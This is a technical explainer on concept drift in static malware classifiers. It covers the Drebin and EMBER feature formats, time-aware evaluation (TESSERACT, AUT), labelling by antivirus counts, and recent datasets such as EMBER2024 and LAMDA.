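# Concept drift in malware classifiers whose training data adversaries keep changing

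## How static malware classifiers work and why their data do not stand still

A malware classifier is software that sorts files into malicious and benign ones. Traditional antivirus products match files against signatures, which are patterns that analysts derive from known threats. A machine-learning classifier instead fits a statistical model to a large collection of labelled files, then uses it to classify files that no analyst has examined. Static classifiers use only static features, which are properties that software can read from a file without running it, such as the functions it imports, the permissions it requests, the strings it contains and the sizes of its sections. They can therefore identify malware before it runs and does any damage.

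A static malware classifier works as long as new files resemble its training files. Over time they stop doing so, because malware authors alter their programs to escape detection and ordinary developers adopt new libraries and abandon old ones. A classifier that isn't updated therefore loses accuracy. Researchers call the underlying change in the data concept drift. The reasons for it are easiest to see by following a file through a classifier and looking at what the model receives in place of the program.

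### An Android app in Drebin

*DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presents an Android detector whose steps can all be inspected. Drift researchers still use its feature format.

An Android app comes as an archive that includes a manifest, where the developer declares what the app needs, and a file of compiled code. Drebin extracts eight sets of strings from these two files. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the intents it listens for (messages through which Android announces events such as a phone restart). The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions of the Android programming interface (API), the permissions those calls actually use, calls the designers regarded as suspicious, and network addresses.

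Suppose the app belongs to FakeInstaller, a malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or origin) whose members hide inside repackaged copies of popular apps and send text messages to premium-rate numbers. The app's manifest requests the `SEND_SMS` permission, and its code calls a function that sends messages. Drebin represents the app as a vector with one position for every string in the training data, about 545,000 in Arp and colleagues' experiments. Each position is 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if it doesn't, so nearly all of the vector is zeros.

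The model is a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight per position. A positive weight pushes towards a malware verdict and a negative one towards benign. The score is then a plain sum:

f(x) = Σ w_s, taken over every string s in app x

The classifier labels an app as malware if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. For FakeInstaller, Arp and colleagues list the five largest average contributions to this score: 1.12 for a message-sending call, 0.84 for the `SEND_SMS` permission, 0.57 for telephony hardware, 0.52 for a second message-sending call and 0.50 for permission to read the phone's state. Together they add 3.55 to the score, before subtracting anything for the app's benign features.

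Suppose the next version contacts a server whose name never occurred in the training data. The vector has no position for that name, so the name has no weight and adds nothing to the score. In another family, GoldDream, a single server name made the second-largest contribution, 0.93. When the operators of such a family move to a new server, their app's score drops by that much even though its behaviour has not changed.

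Arp and colleagues also tried withholding whole families from training. Drebin had difficulty detecting these families, but adding ten samples of a family back to the training data raised average detection by more than 25 percent, since members of a family are often the same app with slight modifications. The data are from 2010 to 2012, so the figure is out of date.

### A Windows program in EMBER

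The EMBER dataset, which Anderson and Roth released in *EMBER* (2018), handles unfamiliar strings differently. It covers 1.1 million Windows programs in the Portable Executable format, which consists of headers followed by sections of code and data. The dataset holds eight groups of raw features for each file and comes with code that turns them into numbers.

One of the published records describes a file of 33,334 bytes that first appeared in January 2017. It imports 41 functions, including `GetTickCount` from the Windows library `KERNEL32.dll`. Its code section is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of 6.37 (entropy measures how random the bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8). The file contains 170 printable strings, none of them a web address. Quantities like these go into the vector more or less directly, along with a histogram of the 256 possible byte values.

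Names are harder to encode, because nobody can list in advance every function that a program might import. EMBER uses the hashing trick, in which a hash function, which always turns the same string into the same number, assigns each name to one of a fixed set of slots. There are 256 slots for library names, 1,024 for pairs of library and function, 128 for exported functions, and 50 each for the sizes, entropies and in-memory sizes of named sections. The length of the vector therefore doesn't depend on how many names exist. The vector originally had 2,351 numbers. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) recounts that the dataset's second version added a group for data directories, the header entries that point to tables such as the imports. This lengthened the vector to 2,381 numbers.

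EMBER's hash function assigns a slot even to a function name that never occurred in training, usually one shared with older names, and the model treats them all alike. If the older names were typical of goodware (benign software), the new name counts towards a benign classification only because of where the hash function put it. Drebin instead ignores new strings. Both models need retraining before their output can reflect what a new string indicates.

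Anderson and Roth trained a model of 100 decision trees on these vectors. Each tree applies a short series of tests to individual numbers in a file's vector and outputs a value. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and their combined output is the file's score. With the threshold at 0.871, the model detected about 93% of the malware in the test set while flagging fewer than 0.1% of benign files.

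That result is also historical, and the data were easy because Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and as benign only if none had. The successor dataset, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It contains 3.2 million files collected from September 2023 to December 2024, plus a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first. *EMBER2024* also extends the vector to 2,568 numbers, including 88 features for parsing errors and warnings, because files packed or modified after compilation often do not parse cleanly.

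A reliable label may come weeks after the file itself, which is a problem for everyone who retrains a classifier. Joyce and colleagues labeled files using VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products. They used the most recent scan available, which for any file that looked benign had to be at least 30 days after first submission. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it in that scan and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the files in between.

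The two formats also differ in how they can drift. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues separate features that new data can introduce, such as a library name, from features that exist for any file, such as its size. All of Drebin's features can be introduced by new data, but in EMBER only the string groups can. Feature-space drift occurs when new samples bring features never seen before, which a maintainer can ignore or add at the next retraining. Data-space drift occurs when the values or frequencies of known features change. The Android apps that Chen and colleagues collected contained about 100,000 distinct features in early 2015 and 3.6 million by the end of 2021, though these counts do not show whether the new features matter much for accuracy.

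### Error rates and the F1 score

Arp and colleagues report that Drebin detected 94% of malware and falsely flagged 1% of benign apps. For a hypothetical batch of 10,000 files, a tenth of them malicious, those rates give the following counts.

| | Verdict: malware | Verdict: benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Really malware (1,000)** | 940 true positives | 60 false negatives |
| **Really goodware (9,000)** | 90 false positives | 8,910 true negatives |

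The true positive rate is the share of malware that the classifier catches, 940 / 1,000 = 94%. Recall and detection rate are other names for it. The false positive rate is the share of goodware that it wrongly flags, 90 / 9,000 = 1%. Precision is the share of malware verdicts that are correct, 940 / 1,030, or about 91%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.93

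F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it does not count true negatives. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the few files it scores as most likely to be malware.

F1 depends on the share of malware in the batch, which is easy to forget when comparing papers. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same but only 1 file in 100 is malicious, then in a batch of 10,000 files the classifier catches 94 of the 100 malicious files and raises 99 false alarms on the other 9,900. Precision falls to about 49% and F1 to 0.64, even though the classifier has not changed.

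Drebin's 94% also does not measure how well the model performs as it ages. Arp and colleagues split their apps into training and test sets at random, so the model learned from apps of the same months as those in the test. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, trained the same kind of model on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones. After ten months, the average score of malware had fallen to the benign side of the threshold.

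### What concept drift is

Write x for a file's feature vector and y for its true label. The files in circulation at a given time have a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a file with features x and label y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each feature vector, and p(y|x) is the probability that a file with that vector has label y, malicious or benign. Concept drift is any change in p(x, y) over time, caused by a change in either factor, so that a trained model no longer fits new data.

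A change in p(x) alone can have harmless causes. Suppose thousands of games start using a new Android function. Feature vectors that used to be rare become common, but files with those vectors were benign before and still are, so p(y|x) has not changed. The classifier may still misclassify these games because its training data contained few similar examples.

For a change in p(y|x), take a feature that Angioni and colleagues found in their 2014 apps. Their classifier had given the string `http://www.google.com` a weight of −0.44, making it a sign of goodware, while the share of malware containing it was climbing by nearly five percentage points a month. Invented round numbers show what follows. Suppose 540 of 900 benign apps contain the string and 10 of 100 malicious ones do. An app with the string is then malicious with a probability of about 2%. Once 50 of the 100 malicious apps contain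 it, the probability is above 8%, and the weight that the model learned from the older data now works in the malware's favour. (If goodware had taken up the string at the same pace, the probability would have stayed put. What counts is the difference between the classes.)

Conversely, the `USER_PRESENT` intent, which some malware used to trigger its malicious service, had a weight of +0.80 but was disappearing from malware.

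In the web address example, p(x) also changed, as is typical, because the string became more common overall. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) distinguish covariate shift (a change in p(x)), label shift (a change in p(y), the overall share of malware) and concept shift (a change in p(y|x)). They add that the three are hard to disentangle in finite samples, so security researchers commonly call all of them concept drift.

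They did try to measure both shifts on two Android datasets, using one distance between old and new feature vectors as a proxy for covariate shift and another for concept shift. Both distances grew over the first year of testing. But the second compares a trained neural network's internal representations of the files, which can be done without the files' true labels, so it is at best indirect evidence about p(y|x).

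Researchers also disagree about whether malware drift is "real" or "virtual", terms from the general machine learning literature. In the introduction to *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) call malware drift virtual because the distribution of the data varies while the concept does not. A few pages later, they call any observable change in p(y|x) real. Alam and colleagues describe the evolution of malware as real drift and reserve "virtual" for much of the change in goodware.

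This disagreement is mostly about what "concept" means, rather than about the facts. If the concept is the idea of malicious software, it has hardly changed, since a program that secretly sends premium messages was malware in 2012 and still is today. If the concept is the relation between feature vectors and labels, p(y|x), it does change, because many different programs can share a feature vector, and when the mix of programs behind that vector changes, p(y|x) changes too. The second meaning is the relevant one for a static classifier, which receives only the feature vector and not the program itself.

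### Drift that malware authors cause on purpose

Malware changes partly for reasons unrelated to classifiers. Singh and colleagues describe natural evolution, in which malware authors fix bugs and add functions as any programmer does, and environmental evolution, in which a new compiler or library version changes the resulting file even though the author's code is the same. Harang and Ducau note in *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen’s Race* that the malware population also turns over as operators retire old campaigns and new ones replace them.

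Adversarial drift is the part of concept drift that comes from malware authors changing their files to avoid detection. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues wrote about it as early as 2013, in *Approaches to adversarial drift*. According to Baqazi's course slides on that paper, which have the same title, it covers changes that adversaries design either to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. Later evasion matters because the defender keeps retraining the classifier, and each new population of malware can be a response to the previous model. However, the malware author's intent is not visible in the data. A string may disappear from malware because it helped detectors identify it or because the author changed tools, and the damage to the classifier is the same in both cases.

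Three techniques account for much of the deliberate change in static features:

- **Packing** compresses or encrypts a program's code and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory when the program runs.
- **Obfuscation** rewrites code or data so that people and analysis tools find it harder to read, while the program's behaviour stays the same.
- **Polymorphism** is the automatic production of many variants that behave alike but differ in their bytes, for instance because each carries the same code encrypted with a different key.

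All three change what a static classifier reads. The common packer UPX, for example, puts the packed code in a section named UPX1 and reserves an empty section named UPX0 for the unpacked version. The section names, sizes and entropies in an EMBER vector then describe the packer more than the program inside.

Singh and colleagues had some evidence that malware's packing changes much faster than the code inside it. They unpacked more than 3,500 samples of three malware families, spanning over five years, and found negligible drift in which pairs of machine instructions occurred next to each other. They warned against extending this result to malware in general, and three families from before 2012 are a weak basis for doing so. Still, the finding suggests that the amount of drift depends on the features measured as well as on the malware.

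### How altered files get into the training data

Analysts and antivirus products eventually recognise many evasive files, which then enter the next training set correctly labelled as malware. These files are useful to the defender because they show what malware authors have recently been trying. Malware authors change their files to evade detection, and the effect on the training data is a by-product.

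In a poisoning attack, the attacker places samples in the training data to change what the model learns, and it doesn't matter whether those samples infect any computers. A poisoned sample may have a wrong label, or a correct label and features chosen to mislead the model. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2012 that even when a malware family drifts very little, its classifier stays reliable only as long as nobody poisons the training data. Regular retraining, the usual response to drift, gives attackers repeated opportunities to poison the data.

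Defenders can also alter samples. In adversarial training, they change known malware so that the current model misclassifies it, then train on the result, still labeled as malware. An algorithm chooses the changes by testing them against a particular model, and real malware authors may not choose the same ones. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, a thesis on security classifiers, makes a related distinction between the drift that arises as members of the malicious class try to avoid detection and adversarial examples, which an algorithm finds by searching for objects that a detector confidently misclassifies as benign.

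Research has tended to examine changes in malware over time and deliberately perturbed samples separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) addresses this gap by testing Android detectors against both, using apps from a period of more than a decade. Testing both matters in practice because a model that resists an algorithm's alterations of last year's malware may still fail on the malware that people write next year.

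## Measuring how fast a classifier decays

A researcher can measure how fast a classifier loses accuracy by training it on files up to a certain date and testing it on files that appeared afterwards. Time decay is the fall in measured performance as the test files get later. Many papers on malware classifiers never measured it, because their tests ignored dates. A common method is ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher shuffles all the files and divides them into ten parts. The researcher trains the classifier on nine parts and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. This works well when the distribution of files doesn't change, but with malware it overstates performance, because the training set contains relatives of the test files.

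Suppose a malware family first appears in June and has 100 variants by December. After shuffling, about 90 variants land in the training set and 10 in the test set, so the classifier only has to recognise close copies of files it was trained on. A classifier deployed in May would have been trained on none of the 100. Arp and colleagues' experiment with withheld families showed that training on even a few variants from a family helps a great deal.

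### Three conditions for a realistic test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a test that resembles real use:

1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the goodware come from the same stretch of time. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share among the files that the classifier will meet in use.

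They then measured the effect of breaking these rules. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, from the public archive AndroZoo. The classifiers included Drebin and MaMaDroid, which describes an app by the probabilities that calls to one part of the Android API lead to calls to another. In the realistic test, they trained both classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016 without retraining.

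In an extended version of *TESSERACT* with the same title, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid and added DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. All F1 scores below come from tests with about 10% malware in both the training and test sets.

| How the researchers split the apps | Drebin, 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | Drebin, 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin, 2014–2018 |
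|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test set includes apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Goodware and malware come from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All conditions met | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

These are historical results on classifiers that nobody has updated since 2014. Between the first row and the last, Drebin falls from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid from 0.83 to 0.32. Some of the drop may come from having fewer training examples rather than from the apps' dates, because cross-validation trains on nine tenths of three years' apps, while the realistic test trains on a single year's.

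Breaking the first condition means the classifier trains on data from after the test period. This inflates scores even when the test consists of old malware, because a training set from a later year often contains descendants of the old families. That is why the scores in the second row are higher than those in the last. Detecting old malware is useful, but high scores on it do not indicate how well the classifier will do next year.

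The second condition guards against a classifier that learns to separate apps by date. If all the malware is from 2013 and all the goodware from 2016, any Android function introduced in 2015 is a perfect sign of goodware, and the model will use it. Pendlebury and colleagues found that this inflated F1, to 0.77 for Drebin. In the extended study, the same mistake lowered Drebin's F1 to 0.30, well below the realistic 0.47, and hardly changed DeepDrebin's. A likely reason is that a shortcut based on dates helps only if the two classes in the test set differ in date in the same way. Mismatched periods therefore make a result unreliable, and a reader can't correct for them by assuming that the true score is lower.

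The third condition applies only to the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues found published estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranging from 6% to 18.8%, and chose 10%. MaMaDroid's reported F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both the training and test sets, while keeping the dates in the right order, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, so the decay seemed to have disappeared.

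A classifier can get an F1 of about 0.95 on a test set that is 90% malware without distinguishing malware from benign files. If it labels every file as malware, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.9. On a test set that is 10% malware, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.18.

### Area under time

One F1 score for a two-year test period conceals when the errors happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate a separate score for each month, using only that month's files, and then summarise the monthly scores in a single number. They call it area under time (AUT), because it is the area under the curve that the monthly scores trace, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

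AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_k+1)] / 2, taken over k = 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of test months and f(x_k) is the score in month k. The score is usually F1, though precision or recall also work. For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. Their sum, 2.10, divided by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70.

Very different histories can lead to the same number, as these invented scores show.

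| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Sudden collapse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Dip and recovery | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

AUT does not distinguish the classifier that collapsed, whose owner needs to act at once, from the one that recovered, which may need no action. The formula also gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, although the last month matters most to someone deciding whether to retrain today. In the second row, AUT is 0.70 while the plain average is 0.65, because the final month's very low score counts for less.

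To deal with this, Kan and colleagues also calculate AUT over shorter windows. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over all 48 test months. Year by year it was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the loss came in the first two years. Over three-month windows it varied much more. It started at 0.75, fell to 0.31 just after the second year, rose to 0.55 near the end of the fourth, and finished at 0.14. The starting score was already 0.10 below Drebin's cross-validation score, so part of the gap in the earlier table was there from the start, and the rest is decay.

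The length of the test can also change which classifier looks best. Over 24 months, Pendlebury and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.64 for the neural network, 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Over 48 months, Kan and colleagues found no advantage for the network, which scored 0.49 to Drebin's 0.50. The network was ahead in the second year but behind in the third.

Kan and colleagues also tested two other file types and concluded that drift was less pronounced in both. For Windows programs, they used EMBER data from 2017 and 2018, trained on the first three months and measured an AUT of 0.80 over the remaining 21 months. For PDF files, they used a collection from 2012, trained on four weeks and measured an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks.

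They suggest that Windows malware and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, which may be true, but these two tests are weak evidence for it. Ten weeks is a very short time in which to observe decay, as they acknowledge. The Windows files were 37% malware, which raises F1 compared with the 10% in the Android data. The main fall in the Windows scores came in January 2018, when EMBER's creators had deliberately begun to include malware that was harder to detect, so it reflects their choice of files at least as much as changes in malware.

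### Labels from antivirus counts

All these scores depend on labels, and nobody has examined hundreds of thousands of apps by hand. Pendlebury and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, relied on VirusTotal's antivirus scans. They labelled an app benign if no product flagged it and malicious if four or more did. They dropped apps with one to three detections, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo.

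The threshold is a convention that varies between studies. The PDF collection used five detections, as did Joyce and colleagues, while the original EMBER dataset used 40. A higher threshold makes the labels more certain but also makes the test easier.

Dropping the doubtful files is reasonable, but it probably understates a classifier's error rate in use. Researchers don't know what these files are, and Pendlebury and colleagues point out that counting them as either class could disadvantage classifiers whose designers used a different threshold. A classifier in use has to classify them too, however, and they are probably harder than average, given that antivirus products disagree about them. Suppose 87 of every 100 files are clear cases, on which a classifier makes 3 errors, and it makes another 6 on the 13 doubtful ones. Its error rate is 3.4% in the published test and 9% in use.

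Dropping files with only one to three detections may also disguise decay. Antivirus products take time to recognise new malware. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 because earlier research had found that VirusTotal detection counts settle after about a year. If a researcher labels files sooner, some of the newest malware will still have only one to three detections and will be left out of the test. Some will have none and will be labelled goodware, so a classifier that misses it will be scored as correct. Both errors are most common among the latest files, which a decay test is meant to examine.

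EMBER2024 includes a separate set of malware, the challenge files, that initially went undetected. A researcher who labelled these files on the first day would have called them all benign.

### What newer datasets add

Most of the figures so far describe apps from 2014 to 2018. Three projects from 2025 extend the measurements almost to the present, but their estimates of how severe the decay is differ, largely because they measured different things.

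EMBER2024 covers 64 consecutive weeks. Each week contributes 50,500 files, half of them malicious, which makes periods easier to compare. Joyce and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on the first 52 weeks, which ended in September 2024, and tested it on the last 12. At a 1% false positive rate, the model detected 94.48% of the malware. The researchers take such results as a sign that the features resist drift over several weeks. However, the figure pools all 12 weeks, so it measures overall performance rather than the rate of decline, and 12 weeks is short compared with the years covered by the Android studies.

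The same model did worse on malware families that were absent from the training set. The test set includes 2,709 files from 75 such families. Joyce and colleagues combined these with the benign test files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The area was 0.90, compared with 0.997 for the whole test set and 0.57 for the challenge files.

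These three numbers are not directly comparable because precision depends on the share of malware, which is 50% in the whole test set, about 0.9% in the test on new families and about 2% in the test on challenge files. Some of the drop from 0.997 to 0.90 therefore comes from these different shares. They are a weaker explanation for the result on challenge files, where the model did far worse than on new families despite the larger share of malware. It seems that a few months of drift do little harm to the detection of familiar malware, but that files that initially evade antivirus products also tend to evade this classifier.

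The longest test is in *LAMDA*, by Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025). They assembled 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and extracted Drebin's features from each. They trained four kinds of model on the apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test without drift, and never retrained them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree model, averaged over the years in each period.

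| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Goodware wrongly flagged | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

The last column gives the probability that the model assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen malicious app than to a randomly chosen benign one. Random scores would give 0.5.

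An old model misses half of the malware after two or three years, but its false alarms stay rare. Haque and colleagues attribute the rare false alarms to benign apps behaving more consistently over time. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Part of the apparent continuous decline in F1 scores comes from the dataset. Haque and colleagues wanted 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps for each year, but in some years they could not find enough apps with four or more detections. Malware made up 48% of the apps from 2022, 15% in 2023 and 1.6% in 2024. For 2025, 23 of the 44,663 apps were malicious.

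F1 can fall when the share of malware falls, even if the classifier's detection and false-positive rates stay the same. Over 2018–2025, LightGBM detected an average of 36% of malware and flagged 1.3% of goodware. If those rates had never changed, F1 would be 0.52 with the malware share of 2022, 0.34 with that of 2024 and 0.03 with that of 2025. The sharp falls in F1 that Haque and colleagues report, from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, both coincide with a fall in the share of malware. Their averages also give the 23 malicious apps of 2025 as much influence as the 41,648 of 2022.

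Neither the proportion of malware missed nor the ROC AUC depends on the malware share, and both got much worse between the held-back months and 2016–2017, so the early decay is real. The evidence after that is mixed. In 2018–2025 the model missed more malware but also flagged less goodware, as if its threshold had become stricter, and its ROC AUC was slightly higher than in 2016–2017. Because the years differ so much, the safest reading is that most of the decay came in the first two or three years, which agrees with the yearly AUT values for Drebin.

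Haque and colleagues ran the same models on API Graph, an older Android dataset that covers 2012 to 2018. LightGBM's F1 dropped from 0.86 to 0.67 in the first year after the undrifted test, then stayed level at 0.68. The measured decay depends heavily on the dataset, even with the same model and kind of features.

### Fixed false positive rates and reliable confidence

Another weakness of F1 is that it can rise even when false alarms increase, as long as recall rises enough to offset them. Pendlebury and colleagues tried changing the share of malware in the training set, which is legitimate because their third condition restricts only the test set. With 50% malware in training instead of 10%, MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false positives over the 24 test months rose from 274 to 4,160. Despite the large improvement in F1, many users would switch off an antivirus product that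 began blocking fifteen times as many legitimate apps.

The alternative is to fix the false positive rate in advance and report how much malware the classifier detects at that rate. This detection rate does not change with the share of malware in the data, so it can be compared across years and datasets. Joyce and colleagues report their headline figure at a 1% false positive rate, but note that many uses require a false positive rate below 0.1%.

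Measuring a rate that low requires many benign files. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 apps per month, about 900 of them benign, and 0.1% of 900 is less than one app. EMBER2024 has 25,250 benign files per week, which allows about 25 false alarms, enough to estimate a weekly detection rate with some confidence. If the researcher picks the threshold after looking at the test set, the result assumes knowledge that nobody has in practice. It is more realistic to set the threshold on earlier files and then report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, since drift can change either of them.

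Even a good detection rate doesn't measure whether the classifier's confidence is useful. After deployment, true labels arrive late or never, so analysts rely mainly on the model's confidence to decide which verdicts to check. Suppose two classifiers have the same F1 score and each makes 10 errors on the same 100 files, and an analyst has time to check only the 10 verdicts with the lowest confidence. If the first classifier gave its errors the lowest confidence, the analyst finds all 10, but if the second spread its errors evenly across the confidence ranking, the analyst finds only one.

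Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, present AURORA, a framework for evaluating malware classifiers. To measure reliability, they rank a model's verdicts by confidence and plot the error rate as they include more verdicts, starting with the most confident. They then take the area under this curve and subtract the area they would get if every error had lower confidence than every correct verdict, so a perfect ranking scores zero. To measure stability, they take the median of the slopes in F1 score between all pairs of months, so that one odd month has little effect.

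The study's main data came from Hypercube, a collection of Android apps from 2021 to 2024 with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The study tested ten classifiers over 30 months, updating each one every month with 50, 100, 200 or 400 newly labelled apps. It also tested four versions of Transcendent, a method that withholds a verdict when a file looks too unlike the labelled examples of its predicted class. The slope of F1 was negative for every method, number of labels and repetition, so monthly retraining on this scale did not stop the decay.

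The measured decay again depended on the dataset. When Herzog and colleagues ran some of the methods on older collections, F1 declined only mildly on one and not at all on two others, including API Graph. Haque and colleagues also found little further decay on API Graph after the first drop, even without retraining. A method that maintains its performance on API Graph may therefore do so because of the dataset.

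At every number of labels, the method with the highest F1 was not the one with the most reliable confidence. Herzog and colleagues also let each model refuse its least confident verdicts, up to a fixed number per month. A useful confidence score should have removed errors and raised F1 on the remaining files, but F1 fell for most of the classifiers and rose for all four versions of Transcendent. F1 may overstate this failure, because if the refused files are mostly malware, the remaining files contain a smaller share of it, which alone can lower F1.

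The drift detector CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class, on the assumption that errors occur among the distant files. On Hypercube, Herzog and colleagues found the errors concentrated at distances typical of the training data, so CADE gave no warning for much of the malware that the classifier got wrong.

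## Which changes in the data cause the decay

New features appear in enormous numbers as malware authors adopt new libraries, functions and servers, but in the experiments a classifier that learns new weights for its old features usually recovers without them. This gives only limited support to the common explanation for the decay, which is that classifiers miss malware because they have no weights for features that appeared after they were last trained.

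### A classifier with three features

Suppose a linear classifier like Drebin's has three features. Its weights are +2 for sending text messages, +1 for reading the contact list and −1 for having a settings screen, and it adds a constant of −1.5 to every score. It labels an app as malware if the score is positive. A malicious app that sends messages, reads contacts and has no settings screen has the vector (1, 1, 0) and scores 2 + 1 − 1.5 = +1.5.

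The app's author then replaces the usual message-sending call with a library that does not appear in the training data. The vector becomes (0, 1, 0), the score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier labels the variant benign.

A maintainer who has labelled some of these variants could keep the three features and learn new weights, for example raising the weight for contacts to +2. The maintainer could instead add the library as a fourth feature, here with a weight of +1.5.

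| App | SMS, contacts, settings, new library | Original score | Contacts reweighted | Library added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old malware | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| New variant | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Benign address book | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign backup tool | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both changes catch the variant without flagging the address book, but reweighting also flags the backup tool. The backup tool and the variant have identical values for the three old features, so any model that uses only those features, linear or not, must give them the same score. Only the library distinguishes them, and this works only while goodware rarely uses it.

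A new malware variant often has the same feature values as goodware when the classifier uses only three features. With thousands of features, the variant will probably differ from goodware in at least one existing feature, which the model can learn to weigh more heavily. How often that works on real files has to be measured.

### Old features with new weights

Chen and colleagues tested this in *Is It Overkill?* (2023) with about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Every month had at least 2,000 apps, one in ten of them malicious. They compared three versions of the same detector:

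- **Baseline:** they trained it on the first three months of 2015 and never retrained it, then tested it on the other 81 months.
- **Fixed features:** they chose 20,000 Drebin features from the first three months and kept that list to the end. Each month they retrained the model on the latest three months of apps and tested it on the month that followed.
- **Updated features:** they retrained on the same schedule, but each time chose a new list of 20,000 features from the latest three months.

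The detector was a neural network with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues chose the features by ranking them according to their usefulness to a linear support vector machine.

The baseline's F1 fell over time, while both retrained versions kept a high F1. Their curves almost overlapped, with the version that used the fixed feature list slightly ahead in the later years. Chen and colleagues suggest that selecting features monthly may add some that are useful only briefly and hurt the model later.

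They then looked for conditions under which a new list of features would help. They cut the training data to half and to a quarter, because a model with less data might depend more on well-chosen features. They tried lists of 10,000 and 50,000 features. They also replaced the neural network with a linear support vector machine, and with a variant that spreads its weights evenly so that changing a few features can't easily fool it. The two curves stayed close together in every case.

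For Windows, Chen and colleagues used a decision-tree model and about 800,000 malicious and 700,000 benign files from EMBER's 2017 and 2018 data. Here the feature lists could differ only in strings, such as the names of imported and exported functions. The files from the first three months contained 4.4 million distinct strings, and by December 2018 the total had reached 20.7 million. The baseline's F1 dropped by 17% when EMBER's harder malware arrived in early 2018, but the two retrained versions again had nearly the same scores. To test whether strings were simply irrelevant to the model, they repeated the experiment with string features alone. Both versions' F1 scores fell slightly and still overlapped.

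The Windows test is probably the less demanding of the two, because hashing maps millions of strings to a fixed-length vector whether or not the list is up to date. Chen and colleagues suggest that this stabilises the features.

On Android, the models with the old and updated feature lists performed about equally well, even though their features were almost entirely different. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the old list's 20,000 features were still active, meaning that at least one app in the three-month window had them. That was about a tenth as many as in the updated list for that window, which shared just 644 features with the original. The features that were still active had been more important than average from the start, with a mean importance score of 0.054, against 0.032 for those that were no longer active.

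Chen and colleagues ruled out low weights on the new features as the reason the updated list made no difference. In the last window, the new features had an average weight of 0.0104, against 0.0008 for the still-active features that the update had removed. They also took the average correlation between the two groups, 0.0024, as evidence against a second explanation, that the new features were just stand-ins for the removed ones and so swapping them achieved nothing.

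That last check cannot rule out some redundancy between removed and new features, because it averages correlations over about 29 million pairs (1,495 removed features times 19,356 new ones). Even if each removed feature correlated perfectly with one new feature and not at all with the others, the average would be only 1/19,356, or about 0.00005, which is as close to zero as one would expect without any redundancy. Redundancy is therefore still a possible explanation, and it would fit the main result well.

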